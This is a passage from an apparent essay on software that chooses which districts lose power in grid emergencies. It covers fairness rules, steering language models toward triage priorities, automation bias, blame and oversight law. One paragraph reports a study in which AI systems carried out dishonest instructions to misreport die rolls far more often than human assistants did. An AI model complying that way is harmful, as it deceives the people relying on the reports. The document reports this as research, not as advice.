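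Other places publish less. Louisiana consumer advocate Cappel-Vickery (2025) wrote in *100K Louisianans Were Left Without Power. Without Transmission Planning, It’ll Keep Happening*, less than three weeks after the New Orleans cuts, that the public did not know how power companies choose which areas to cut, and urged regulators to make the companies explain.

### Money as a harm weight

Economists already have a weight for the harm done by power cuts. It is called the value of lost load, and it is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they do not receive. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) used a survey to estimate it at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage in Texas, and ERCOT recommended that figure for planning. Planners can compare the figure with the price of a new power station, but it is a poor guide to the third day of a cold spell,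 when another hour without heating does far more harm than the first.

When an operator chooses between districts, using one average value per megawatt-hour for the whole region favors none of them. Using a separate value for each district can favor the richer ones. Suppose a typical household in each of two districts uses 2 kilowatt-hours in an hour. Households in the richer district would pay $30 to avoid losing power for that hour, and those in the poorer district would pay $12. These amounts equal $15,000 and $6,000 per megawatt-hour, so a program that minimizes the total cost will cut off the poorer district every time. Yet paying $12 may be a bigger sacrifice for a poorer household than paying $30 is for a richer one.

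PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) points out that analysts often build these values from income and property prices, so lost time and spoiled belongings count for less in a poor home. Brattle weighted its household results to match the mix of incomes, electricity use, and urban and rural homes in Texas. This makes the average representative, but it can't correct for poorer people having less money to offer. More detailed data may make the choice less fair. *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions*, by Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues, describes using such data as a trade-off between efficiency and equity.

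The problem remains when a program counts megawatts instead of dollars. In a fire-weather power cut, a program that minimizes the total load lost will tend to keep power on for the people who use the most, who may be those with large houses. *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) therefore compares minimizing lost load with an objective based only on community vulnerability and a third that combines the two. The bias can reverse when an operator has to shed a fixed amount of load, because a program that minimizes the number of households cut off will then choose the households that use the most power.

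### Two fairness rules and what they cost

Instead of adjusting the weights, engineers can add a rule about how evenly the losses fall. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, cap the share of its demand that any one place can lose:

si ≤ γ × (s1 + s2 + … + sN) / N

Here si is the share of demand cut at place i, N is the number of places, and γ is a number above 1 that someone has to choose. With γ at 1.5 and an average cut of 10 percent, no place may lose more than 15 percent. The method trains a neural network beforehand to predict which limits will matter, so that a computer can solve the rest of the problem in milliseconds.

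The other rule minimizes the largest loss anyone suffers. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) connects it to the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. The paper also defines the price of fairness as the extra load shed under a fairness rule, divided by the minimum load that had to be shed.

When a local line is overloaded, sharing power cuts fairly between districts can mean cutting more power in total. Suppose the load on the line must fall by 42 MW, and two districts each use 100 MW. Each megawatt cut in district X reduces the line's load by a full megawatt, but each megawatt cut in district Y reduces it by only half a megawatt.

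| Rule | Cut in X (MW) | Cut in Y (MW) | Total (MW) | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 42 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| No district above 1.5 times the average share | 36 | 12 | 48 | 14 percent |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off district | 28 | 28 | 56 | 33 percent |

People in Y might reasonably object to losing 28 MW so that X can avoid losing 14 MW. No formula can settle that disagreement, but an operator or a regulator can at least see how much power each area would lose under each option.

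On a more realistic grid, sharing the losses more fairly can add little to the total power cut. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) simulated power cuts during fire weather on a 73-node network, using real demand and fire-risk data from California for ten days in June 2021. With no fairness rule, the program cut 13.7 percent of demand. With a higher penalty for cutting power to places that had already lost the most, the total rose to 14.7 percent, and the losses were spread much more evenly.

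The program did far worse with a badly chosen rule, which was to narrow the gap between the places that lost the most and the least power. It cut 43.7 percent of demand, and seems to have narrowed the gap by blacking out people whose power it could have kept on. Engineers can catch this mistake in a simulation if they check the total demand cut as well as the fairness score.

Sundar and colleagues found that the extra load shed to make losses fairer also depends heavily on the emergency. They tested 9,765 combinations of damaged lines on a 14-node network. In the worst case, minimizing the largest loss shed 11 times as much load as necessary, probably in part because that objective does nothing to reduce the smaller losses. They also doubled the harm weight on two of the ten loads. Those two lost less, but others lost more, and overall inequality barely changed. Harm weights protect the customers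 someone has identified, but spreading the remaining loss fairly takes a separate rule. Adding a fairness limit to the weights made the losses more even and still protected the two favored loads.

Equal treatment is only one idea of fairness. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews notions that range from strict equality to merit. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of fairness in restoring power after a disaster. Horizontal fairness gives communities similar service, while vertical fairness gives more to those an outage would hurt most. On the paper's 33-node test network, some plans that favored vulnerable communities cost less than the plan based on equal service.

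The details of a formula can reverse its purpose. Zhou and colleagues include an optional limit meant to make cuts independent of features such as age or income. They multiply each place's cut by its score on the feature and keep the sum small. Neither number can be negative, so the limit discourages cuts wherever the score is high. It therefore protects places with a large share of elderly residents if the score measures that share, and rich places if the score measures income.

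### Giving a model a medic's priorities

Nobody seems to have tested whether software can learn an experienced grid operator's priorities. The closest experiments come from medical triage, many of them from In the Moment, a program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2022. It studies decisions that have no agreed right answer, even among experts, using battlefield and mass-casualty triage as test cases. Researchers measure the traits that lead medics to choose differently, build software that can reproduce those traits, and test whether people will delegate decisions to it.

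Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios around six such traits, which they call decision-maker attributes. Each has a rough equivalent in a power cut:

| Attribute | What a high setting means in triage | Possible equivalent in a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the protocol even when an exception might do better | Keep to the published order of feeders |
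| Fairness | Treat people alike whatever their group, status or past | Rotate cuts without regard to who lives where |
| Risk aversion | Accept a somewhat worse expected result to avoid a very bad one | Cut more load than is probably needed |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones | Keep supplying those who have power now |
| Moral desert | Favor people who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries | Spare districts that saved power when asked |
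| Utilitarianism | Do the most good overall | Choose the set of feeders with the lowest total harm |

To steer a language model toward an attribute, the researchers add to its instructions a description of how a person high or low in that attribute behaves. They ask the same question several times with the wanted description and several times with its opposite. Each answer counts as a vote for the chosen option under the wanted description and against it under the opposite. If the high-fairness instructions produce option A four times and B once, and the low-fairness instructions produce A twice and B three times, A scores 4 − 2 = 2 and B scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the system chooses A.

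Without steering, the best model, a version of Llama 2, matched the target about half the time. The description alone raised this to 79.6 percent for high targets and 76.1 percent for low ones, and adding the voting raised it to 83.0 and 86.4 percent. But a match meant that the model's choice agreed with the label a scenario's author had assigned. The test did not use medics' actual choices, and the authors had designed the labels to be obvious.

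*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) ran the scenarios on newer models, using descriptions but no voting. In one case, a car has hit a thief and the person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unsteered model treats the thief first, but when steered toward moral desert, it treats the other person first, citing "moral merit". The four general-purpose models averaged between 65.7 and 75.3 percent, and the one with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than one with 7 billion. Kaleido, a model that rates how far each option supports a given value, reached 82.6 percent, but only 50 percent on fairness.

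In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported frequent errors in the original scenarios, which casts some doubt on the earlier scores. They corrected the set and expanded it to 200 cases. When asked directly, GPT-4o chose the answer that matched a high target 88 percent of the time but the one that matched a low target only 22 percent of the time, so it had strong leanings of its own. The researchers then made the model list the options and relevant factors, weight each factor, drop those that should not count, and add up the scores. Its accuracy rose to 90.5 percent for high targets and 68 percent for low ones.

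That procedure is close to the weighted sum an operator's program would use to choose feeders, except that the language model supplies the weights, which a regulator could read before approving the method. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. Higher scores would show that a model can follow a stated priority, which is useful, but not that the priority is right.

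### Trust in a system that decides as its user does

There is some evidence that experts delegate more readily to a system whose priorities match their own. In an experiment by Summerville and colleagues, cited in *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), both military triage experts and members of the public were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI that they thought made medical decisions as they would.

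Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three equally accurate kinds of AI: one that reasons as a thoughtful person would, one that explains itself accurately but reasons in an unfamiliar way, and one that cannot explain itself. Most preferred the first kind in five of 16 areas, including medical allocation and advice on moral dilemmas. In the two cases the survey examined closely, kidney allocation and self-driving cars, more than a quarter called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. These opinions were about imaginary systems, so they are weaker evidence than the triage experiment.

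This finding is awkward for control rooms, because an operator who has never thought about care homes may trust a program that ignores them more than one that protects them. Keswani and colleagues also report from earlier interviews that many people decide by rules with thresholds, not by adding up weighted factors. For example, an operator's rule might be "never a hospital while anything else is left". A harm weight can only approximate this rule by being very large, but programmers can write it directly as a limit, which an operator would probably find easier to check.

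### When to decide, defer or deviate

A program can also learn priorities from past decisions, but those decisions may have been bad. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, nearly 30 percent of these kidneys are never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can depart from the order to place the kidney faster, but this means passing over patients nearer the front.

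The program estimates the probability p that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. If the coordinator keeps to the order and it fails, the cost is 1. If the coordinator skips the order needlessly, the cost is β, which expresses how much the order matters. The expected costs are therefore:

keep to the order: 1 − p

skip the order: β × p

The two are equal when p = 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, counting a lost kidney as twice as bad as a needless skip. The program therefore keeps to the order if p is above two-thirds.

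The program uses two models made of readable rules, each of which gives a range for p. A model recommends an action if its whole range lies above or below two-thirds, and otherwise it abstains. If both models abstain or they disagree, the program defers to a person. On 21,574 past cases, it decided 93.5 percent and deferred the other 6.5 percent.

The researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare 113 of the learned rules with medical research to find rules that should deviate from past practice. The agent proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of those eight treated kidneys with a recent injury as hard to place, although newer studies suggest that many of these kidneys work well. Doctors have not yet reviewed the proposals, and nobody has used the system on a live case.

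The deferral rule also failed to defer many hard cases. For about 3,000 kidneys, the program acted even though only one of its two models made a confident prediction. Its predictions for these kidneys were right less than 61 percent of the time. A more complex model was right for 70 percent of the kidneys that the program had deferred, so the cases it kept were harder than the ones it deferred.

A load-shedding program could use the same test. In the five-feeder example, the best set changed when the weight on the clinic's feeder passed 6, so the program could act if every plausible weight lay on one side of 6 and otherwise prompt the operator. Auditors could look for districts that operators had habitually cut first for no good reason. But a utility may have only a handful of emergencies to learn from, whereas Pollack and colleagues had more than 100,000 kidneys.

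### Germany's attempt to enact priorities

Pollack and colleagues could set β themselves because they were running a study. For real decisions, someone with public authority has to set it, and Germany's experience with triage shows how hard that can be.

In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court, which had struck down the aircraft law in 2006, ruled that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination should intensive-care beds run short in the pandemic. Parliament passed a law within a year. It required doctors to choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival, and not to count disability, age or remaining life expectancy. Two experienced specialists had to agree on the decision. The law also prohibited ex-post triage, which means withdrawing intensive care from one patient to treat another, even if the new patient had better prospects.

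Emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged the law, and on 23 September 2025 the same court declared its triage rules void. The judges held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to make them, which left the task to the 16 states. They did not reject survival as a criterion. Nearly four years after the court had called for protection, Germany had no valid national rule, even though parliament had agreed on one. A grid operator who wants official priorities should therefore first find out which body can lawfully set them, although Australia's rules do name an office.

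A program can implement an agreed priority incorrectly. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2021) describes a Bavarian program that gave vaccination appointments to people over 80 and to younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. The program ranked people by age and included the younger group by assigning each of them a random age between 80 and 100. As a result, 80-year-olds ranked behind nearly all of the younger group. Few people of that age got appointments, and officials had to contact them manually. Testing the program on a few invented patients would probably have exposed the mistake.

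Correct code does not guarantee acceptance either. Lünich and Kieslich told 1,602 people in Germany that either officials or an algorithm had given vaccine priority to teachers or to prisoners. People thought the decision less legitimate when it favored a group they did not prefer, and this effect was about the same for human and algorithmic decisions. A utility should expect the districts it cuts first to object, whether a person or an algorithm ranked them.

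### From patients to districts

Priorities based on age or merit mean little when an operator must choose between feeders that each serve thousands of people, rather than between two people as a medic does. A thief and the person who tried to stop him may live on the same street. The operator can only compare averages, such as the share of elderly residents, and consider the few individuals whom the utility happens to know about.

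The German law could require doctors to consider only the chance of survival, but a power cut causes many kinds of loss, from spoiled food and cold homes to a stopped sewage pump. People have to agree how to compare these losses before a program can add them up. Treating one patient also rarely changes another's injuries, whereas cutting one feeder can change the voltage nearby or, if it supplies a gas plant, reduce the power available to everyone. A priority list for districts therefore has to draw on a model of the grid.

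Neighborhoods can often take turns going without power in a shortage, whereas patients can't share the last ventilator by the hour. Kody and colleagues' penalty for past losses relies on this turn-taking and has no real equivalent in an emergency room. Some people can't survive even one turn without power, such as a patient whose breathing machine has no battery, so the utility still has to find them and protect them first.

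Medical triage and power cuts may differ most in whose priorities the machine should copy. A medic's judgment about which patient to treat rests on training that most people respect. A grid operator is an expert on the grid but has no special authority to say whether a care home matters more than a school. If a utility set its program to follow the values of whoever was on duty, a neighborhood could lose power on Monday and keep it on Tuesday because the shift had changed.

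## Does delegation lighten the operator's load or only move the blame?

If a regulator sets the priorities and a program applies them, an operator no longer has to decide alone whether a care home matters more than a school. The operator still has to work quickly with scattered information, and still knows that people lost power on that shift. Experiments show that software can help with the time pressure and scattered information, but with some loss of skill and attention. It is less clear whether software eases the moral burden at all, partly because hardly anyone has studied the people who make these choices.

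### Workload in a simulated plant

Chemical plant operators, like grid controllers, face floods of alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers split them into four groups of 23. The first group saw every alarm, and the second had a system that filtered out the less important ones. The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this plus an AI decision support system, so comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI.

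Everyone dealt with three failures. In two, a storage tank was losing pressure, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand or switch to a slow backup. In the hardest, the cooling failed and many alarms went off. The operator could not repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a colleague on site needed to make the repair. The researchers ranked the outcomes from safe to worst, which was an imploded tank or an overheated reactor.

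Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they did. Operators can't fill it in during an emergency, and they find eye trackers and electrode caps intrusive. Amazu and colleagues therefore looked for signs that an operator was struggling in data that a plant's computers already record, such as how quickly operators react and how many alarms they silence. A supervisor who saw those signs could send help before the operator made a mistake.

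*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues from the same group of researchers, reports that AI support improved performance and reduced mental workload. But it also reports that operators who relied on the system's guidance could lose track of what the plant was doing, which leaves them less able to respond if the guidance is wrong. The student participants never had to hurt anyone to save the plant, so the experiment covers only two of the three parts of the operator's burden.

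The effect on grid controllers may be similar. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis based on interviews and questionnaires, found that a more volatile grid has given operators more to do and less time to watch. They generally want more automation, but past experience with new tools has left them unsure whether the next one will work. The experts Svensson interviewed expect automation to make the job more passive again. For example, Nordic operators have activated one kind of reserve power mainly by telephone, and a program is taking over that task. An operator who no longer makes the calls has less work, but also hears less about the state of the power stations.

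### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a process because they think people are slow and unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. People do both badly, because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and skills fade without practice.

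Operators who take over also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. Entergy's staff had about half an hour to shed 500 MW. If a program had been handling the overload and had stopped at 4:20 p.m. without resolving it, the staff might have spent much of that time finding out what it had already tried.

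One of her ironies applies directly to a program that ranks feeders. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't check its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the answer looks acceptable. Another irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Svensson reaches much the same conclusion four decades later. She recommends recurrent training in manual operation and expects operators to need new skills, such as understanding algorithms and dealing with software faults.

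Most trials of decision support would miss this kind of decline. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using a tool. They recommend measuring several effects separately. Suppose a utility ran drills and found the following, in invented figures:

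| Operators in the drill | Good choices |
|---|---|
| Have never used the tool | 70 percent |
| Use it for the first time | 85 percent |
| Use it after a year of regular use | 78 percent |
| Have used it for a year and then lose it | 60 percent |

The tool immediately produces a gain of 15 points. Wang and Baiocchi call the change that comes with regular use the habituation effect. Here it is a loss of 7 points, which leaves a lasting gain of 8. A trial that measured only the first drill would therefore show almost twice the lasting gain. The "skilling effect" is the difference between people who have lost the tool and people who never had it, here a loss of 10 points.

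With these figures, the tool would be worth having as long as it failed in no more than about 44 percent of emergencies. But tools are more likely to fail in an emergency than on an ordinary day. Entergy's load-shedding program was of no use on the one afternoon in years when its staff needed it.

### Following bad advice

With repeated use, people can come to trust an automated system too little or too much. People who see many false alarms start to ignore them, and a program that makes an early mistake may lose its users' trust for good. Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

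In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to report a problem, the students using it missed the problem about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments in front of them showed the correct readings.

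Professionals do better, but they still sometimes defer to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumor cells in tissue images. The AI's advice made them more accurate overall, but in 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct initial estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious.

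The experiment is useful for control rooms because the experts made their own choices before seeing the advice, the order that seemed to help the medical professionals judging injured children. Choosing first did not fully protect the experts. A grid controller who picks B, D and E and then sees the program recommend B, C and E may assume that the program has information the controller lacks. Sometimes it will, but at other times nobody will have entered the clinic into the program.

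Training operators to distrust the program would only lead them to reject its advice when it is right. They need some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong, such as a notice that its list of critical loads is two years old, or that it has not modeled a neighboring network. The second notice could have helped Entergy's operators on 25 May.

### Distress

Moral injury is the lasting distress that can follow when people do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their moral code. The idea fits a dam engineer who has flooded a town, but researchers don't seem to have measured moral injury among dam engineers, train dispatchers or grid controllers after a sacrifice decision. Svensson sensibly recommends that grid companies support their operators' psychological well-being as the job changes, but this advice concerns working conditions in general.

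The nearest evidence comes from other jobs. *Psychological Inflexibility and Psychopathology in 9-1-1 Telecommunicators* (Lilly and Allen, 2015) surveyed 808 people who answer and dispatch emergency calls in the United States. About 18 to 25 percent, depending on how strictly cases were counted, had symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder. They never see the scene, so distance from the victims did not fully protect them. However, they mostly listen to harm that someone else caused, while a grid controller causes harm without hearing it. It is hard to say which is worse.

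Intensive-care staff in the pandemic came closer to making sacrifice decisions. Greenberg, Weston and colleagues surveyed 709 of them in England for *Mental Health of Staff Working in Intensive Care during Covid-19* (2021) and found that 40 percent had symptoms suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder. Because these staff had also worked long hours, feared infection and watched many patients die, the survey cannot show how much of the distress, if any, came from choosing between patients.

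Truog, Mitchell and Daley (2020) argued in *The Toughest Triage* that withdrawing ventilators might leave clinicians with disabling distress, and proposed that hospitals give the decision to a triage committee instead of the clinicians at the bedside. This is Danaher's proposal with people in place of the machine. A committee has the practical advantage that it can explain its decision to the family. Its members still have to live with the choice, but they can share responsibility for it and do not have to go back to nursing the patient.

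None of this research tests whether handing a choice to a program would spare the operator distress. Drone operators have felt remorse even when they broke no rule, which gives some reason to doubt it. An operator who learns that a relay cut power to someone's breathing machine may still feel dreadful, particularly if the control room could have reconnected the feeder sooner. A utility could test this fairly cheaply by surveying its operators after the next emergency and comparing those who chose which feeders to disconnect with those who watched relays do it.

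### Whom people blame

Operators also have to face other people's judgment of their decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked letting a machine decide, even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought a machine couldn't fully think or feel. They found the machine more acceptable when it only gave advice. A utility that announced that software would choose whom to black out should therefore expect complaints even before the software was used.

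People judge a machine differently once it has made the choice, however. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) gave 316 people a story resembling the runaway at Commerce. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants more strongly expected the robot to divert the train than they did the repairman. They generally thought the repairman was permitted to divert it, yet they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing.

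If the same pattern holds for infrastructure, a human operator has a reason to hesitate that a machine does not. Walsh waited at Birds Point as the river rose, and engineers at Wivenhoe worried about flooding a city by releasing water too early. The experiment does not show that fear of blame affected either decision, but it lends Danaher some support, since a machine that protects the larger number of people may attract less blame than a person who does the same.

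People also excuse a person who acts within an organization. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a missile strike that would stop terrorists but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot, an autonomous drone and an AI to the same standard, and most said that any of them should launch. Yet they assigned blame differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike. An operator who cuts power on MISO's orders may be excused for the same reason, while a program running on the utility's own server might not be.

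Delegation can also shield the employer from blame. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible. A utility whose program always cut off the same poor district might therefore face less anger than one whose managers caused the same outages.

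Delegating a decision can shift blame even when no machine is involved. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher had volunteers play a game in which one player could choose a fair or unfair split of money, or leave the choice to a second player who also stood to gain from the unfair split. The losers could pay to punish anyone. They mostly punished whoever had made the final choice and largely spared a player who had passed it on. A manager who lets the night shift choose which feeders to disconnect may avoid blame in the same way.

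### Setting a goal and looking away

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 percent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. Of those who only set the machine a goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, at least 84 percent cheated to some degree.

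People were apparently more comfortable turning a dial toward profit than writing an instruction to lie. In the same study, machines were far more likely than human assistants to carry out a thoroughly dishonest request. Specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The figures do not apply to load shedding, where nobody gets a cash bonus for lying, but the temptation to be vague does. An engineer would probably refuse to write the rule "cut off the poorer district first", but might choose the objective "minimize the total cost of lost load", which can have the same result, without ever checking which district it cuts off. It is harder to hide behind a written list of feeders, an advantage of fixed relay stages that their designers seldom mention. A utility that prefers an objective could run it on a few past emergencies and have whoever chose it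 sign the resulting list of districts.

### Twenty seconds to veto

A car's crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human often absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while an indicator light led the control room operators to think it had closed. They reduced the emergency cooling because their instruments misled them, and much of the early criticism fell on them.

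A later case had a clearer legal result. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never recognized her as a pedestrian and warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, who had been watching a television show on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB put her inattention first among the causes, but it also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention, which Bainbridge's work had made predictable.

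The public may share the prosecutors' instinct. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less than the human.

An operator with a few seconds to veto a program is in this position. Suppose that in the five-feeder example, a program picks B, C and E and will open the breakers in 20 seconds unless the operator stops it. The operator can read the names and might remember the clinic on C, but cannot rerun the voltage calculation or telephone anyone. If the operator lets the program proceed and a patient dies, the log will record that the operator had 20 seconds to stop it and did not. The log will also record the veto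 if the operator stops the program and the line fails.

The veto may not even improve the result. Suppose the program chooses badly in 2 percent of emergencies, and that an operator with 20 seconds catches half of the bad choices but also stops 5 percent of the good ones. In 1,000 emergencies:

bad choices: 20, of which the operator stops 10

good choices: 980, of which the operator stops 49

In an invented example, 20 emergencies go wrong if the operator cannot veto the program's choices. If the operator can, 59 go wrong, because 10 bad choices get through and the operator wrongly stops 49 good ones. This operator's veto would improve the result only if the program chose badly more than about 9 percent of the time. A well-trained operator might do much better, but adding a human to a good program can make things worse while also providing someone to blame.

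A longer countdown would help where the emergency allows one. It would also help to limit the operator's job to acting on information the operator might have and the program lacks, such as a phone call from a hospital. The people who chose the model and the weights would then be responsible for everything else, and the operator would not have to defend a calculation that nobody could have checked in the time available.

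### Who may give the order

North American reliability standards assume that a person is in charge. NERC's transmission operations standard, TOP-001, requires the company that operates a transmission grid to act to keep it reliable, and allows it to order others to act. Local utilities and power stations must obey unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by "operating personnel", and the staff who give these commands must hold a NERC certificate. NERC's emergency standard also requires plans for operator-controlled load shedding that staff can carry out in time to help.

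Separate standards cover automatic relays, so the rules clearly allow machines to disconnect customers under settings that people have approved. An advisory program also fits the rules easily, since a certified operator still gives the order. Where a learned program that gave such orders by itself would fit is much less clear. Penalties for violations fall on the company and can exceed $1 million a day, so in that respect the law protects the operator more than public opinion might.

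The European Union addresses AI more directly. Its AI Act treats as high-risk any AI system that serves as a "safety component" in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating, or in managing road traffic, because a failure could endanger lives, as the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains. The category is narrow, and a system must meet several conditions at once to qualify, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. A fixed relay does not count as AI. A program that adds up harm weights entered by people is harder to classify, so a utility should ask how the rules apply before buying one.

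The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A 20-second countdown would let them stop the system, but it probably would not meet the other requirements.

These duties are not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes the amending law that postponed them, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the critical infrastructure rules and 2 August 2028 for the rules on AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the European standards bodies twice missed the deadline for the technical standards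 that companies would use to comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

The Act does less for the people who lose power. It gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but not when the system is used in critical infrastructure. Public bodies must assess how most other high-risk uses affect fundamental rights, but critical infrastructure is exempt from that too. Both exceptions would cover a program that chose which district to black out, though lawmakers may have been thinking of water pumps and fire alarms, where no individual decision needs explaining.

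Guidance for industrial control is stricter about the technology. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep a person responsible for safety decisions, plan for the AI's failure and preserve the skills to run the plant without it. They also advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. The guidance is not binding, but a utility that ignored it would probably have to explain why at an inquiry after an accident.

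### What the record would have to show

Regulators cannot enforce much of this without knowing where utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days and to disclose their policies for controlling it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission worried about invented output, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and that it will compare the utilities' policies with accepted frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and say whether they are using generative AI or older kinds of machine learning.

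The uses that came up were forecasting outages and demand, inspecting equipment, managing vegetation near power lines and answering customers. Nobody mentioned choosing whom to disconnect. The commission's definition of AI would still cover a program that does this, such as one that ranks feeders by harm weights, because it includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Someone reading the definition literally might argue that it also covers a relay.

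An inventory shows that a program exists but not what it did on a particular night. The expert Wilden interviewed thought most utilities could not reconstruct that. The same article lists output that nobody can audit among the obstacles to wider use.

After the Commerce accident, which involved no AI, the NTSB could follow the decision almost minute by minute, including the chief dispatcher's own words, because people in a control room talk to one another. A program leaves no such record unless its designers make it save one. For a sacrifice decision, the record should include the measurements the program received, the version of the model and the harm weights, each set of feeders it displayed, how long each option was on the screen, and what the operator did. Without the display times, an inquiry could not tell an operator who ignored a warning from one who never had time to read it.

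The EU's AI Act requires organizations to keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months. That minimum may be too short. The lawsuit over Wivenhoe Dam was still going on ten years after the flood, and much of it concerned what the engineers had predicted on particular days.

### An override for residents

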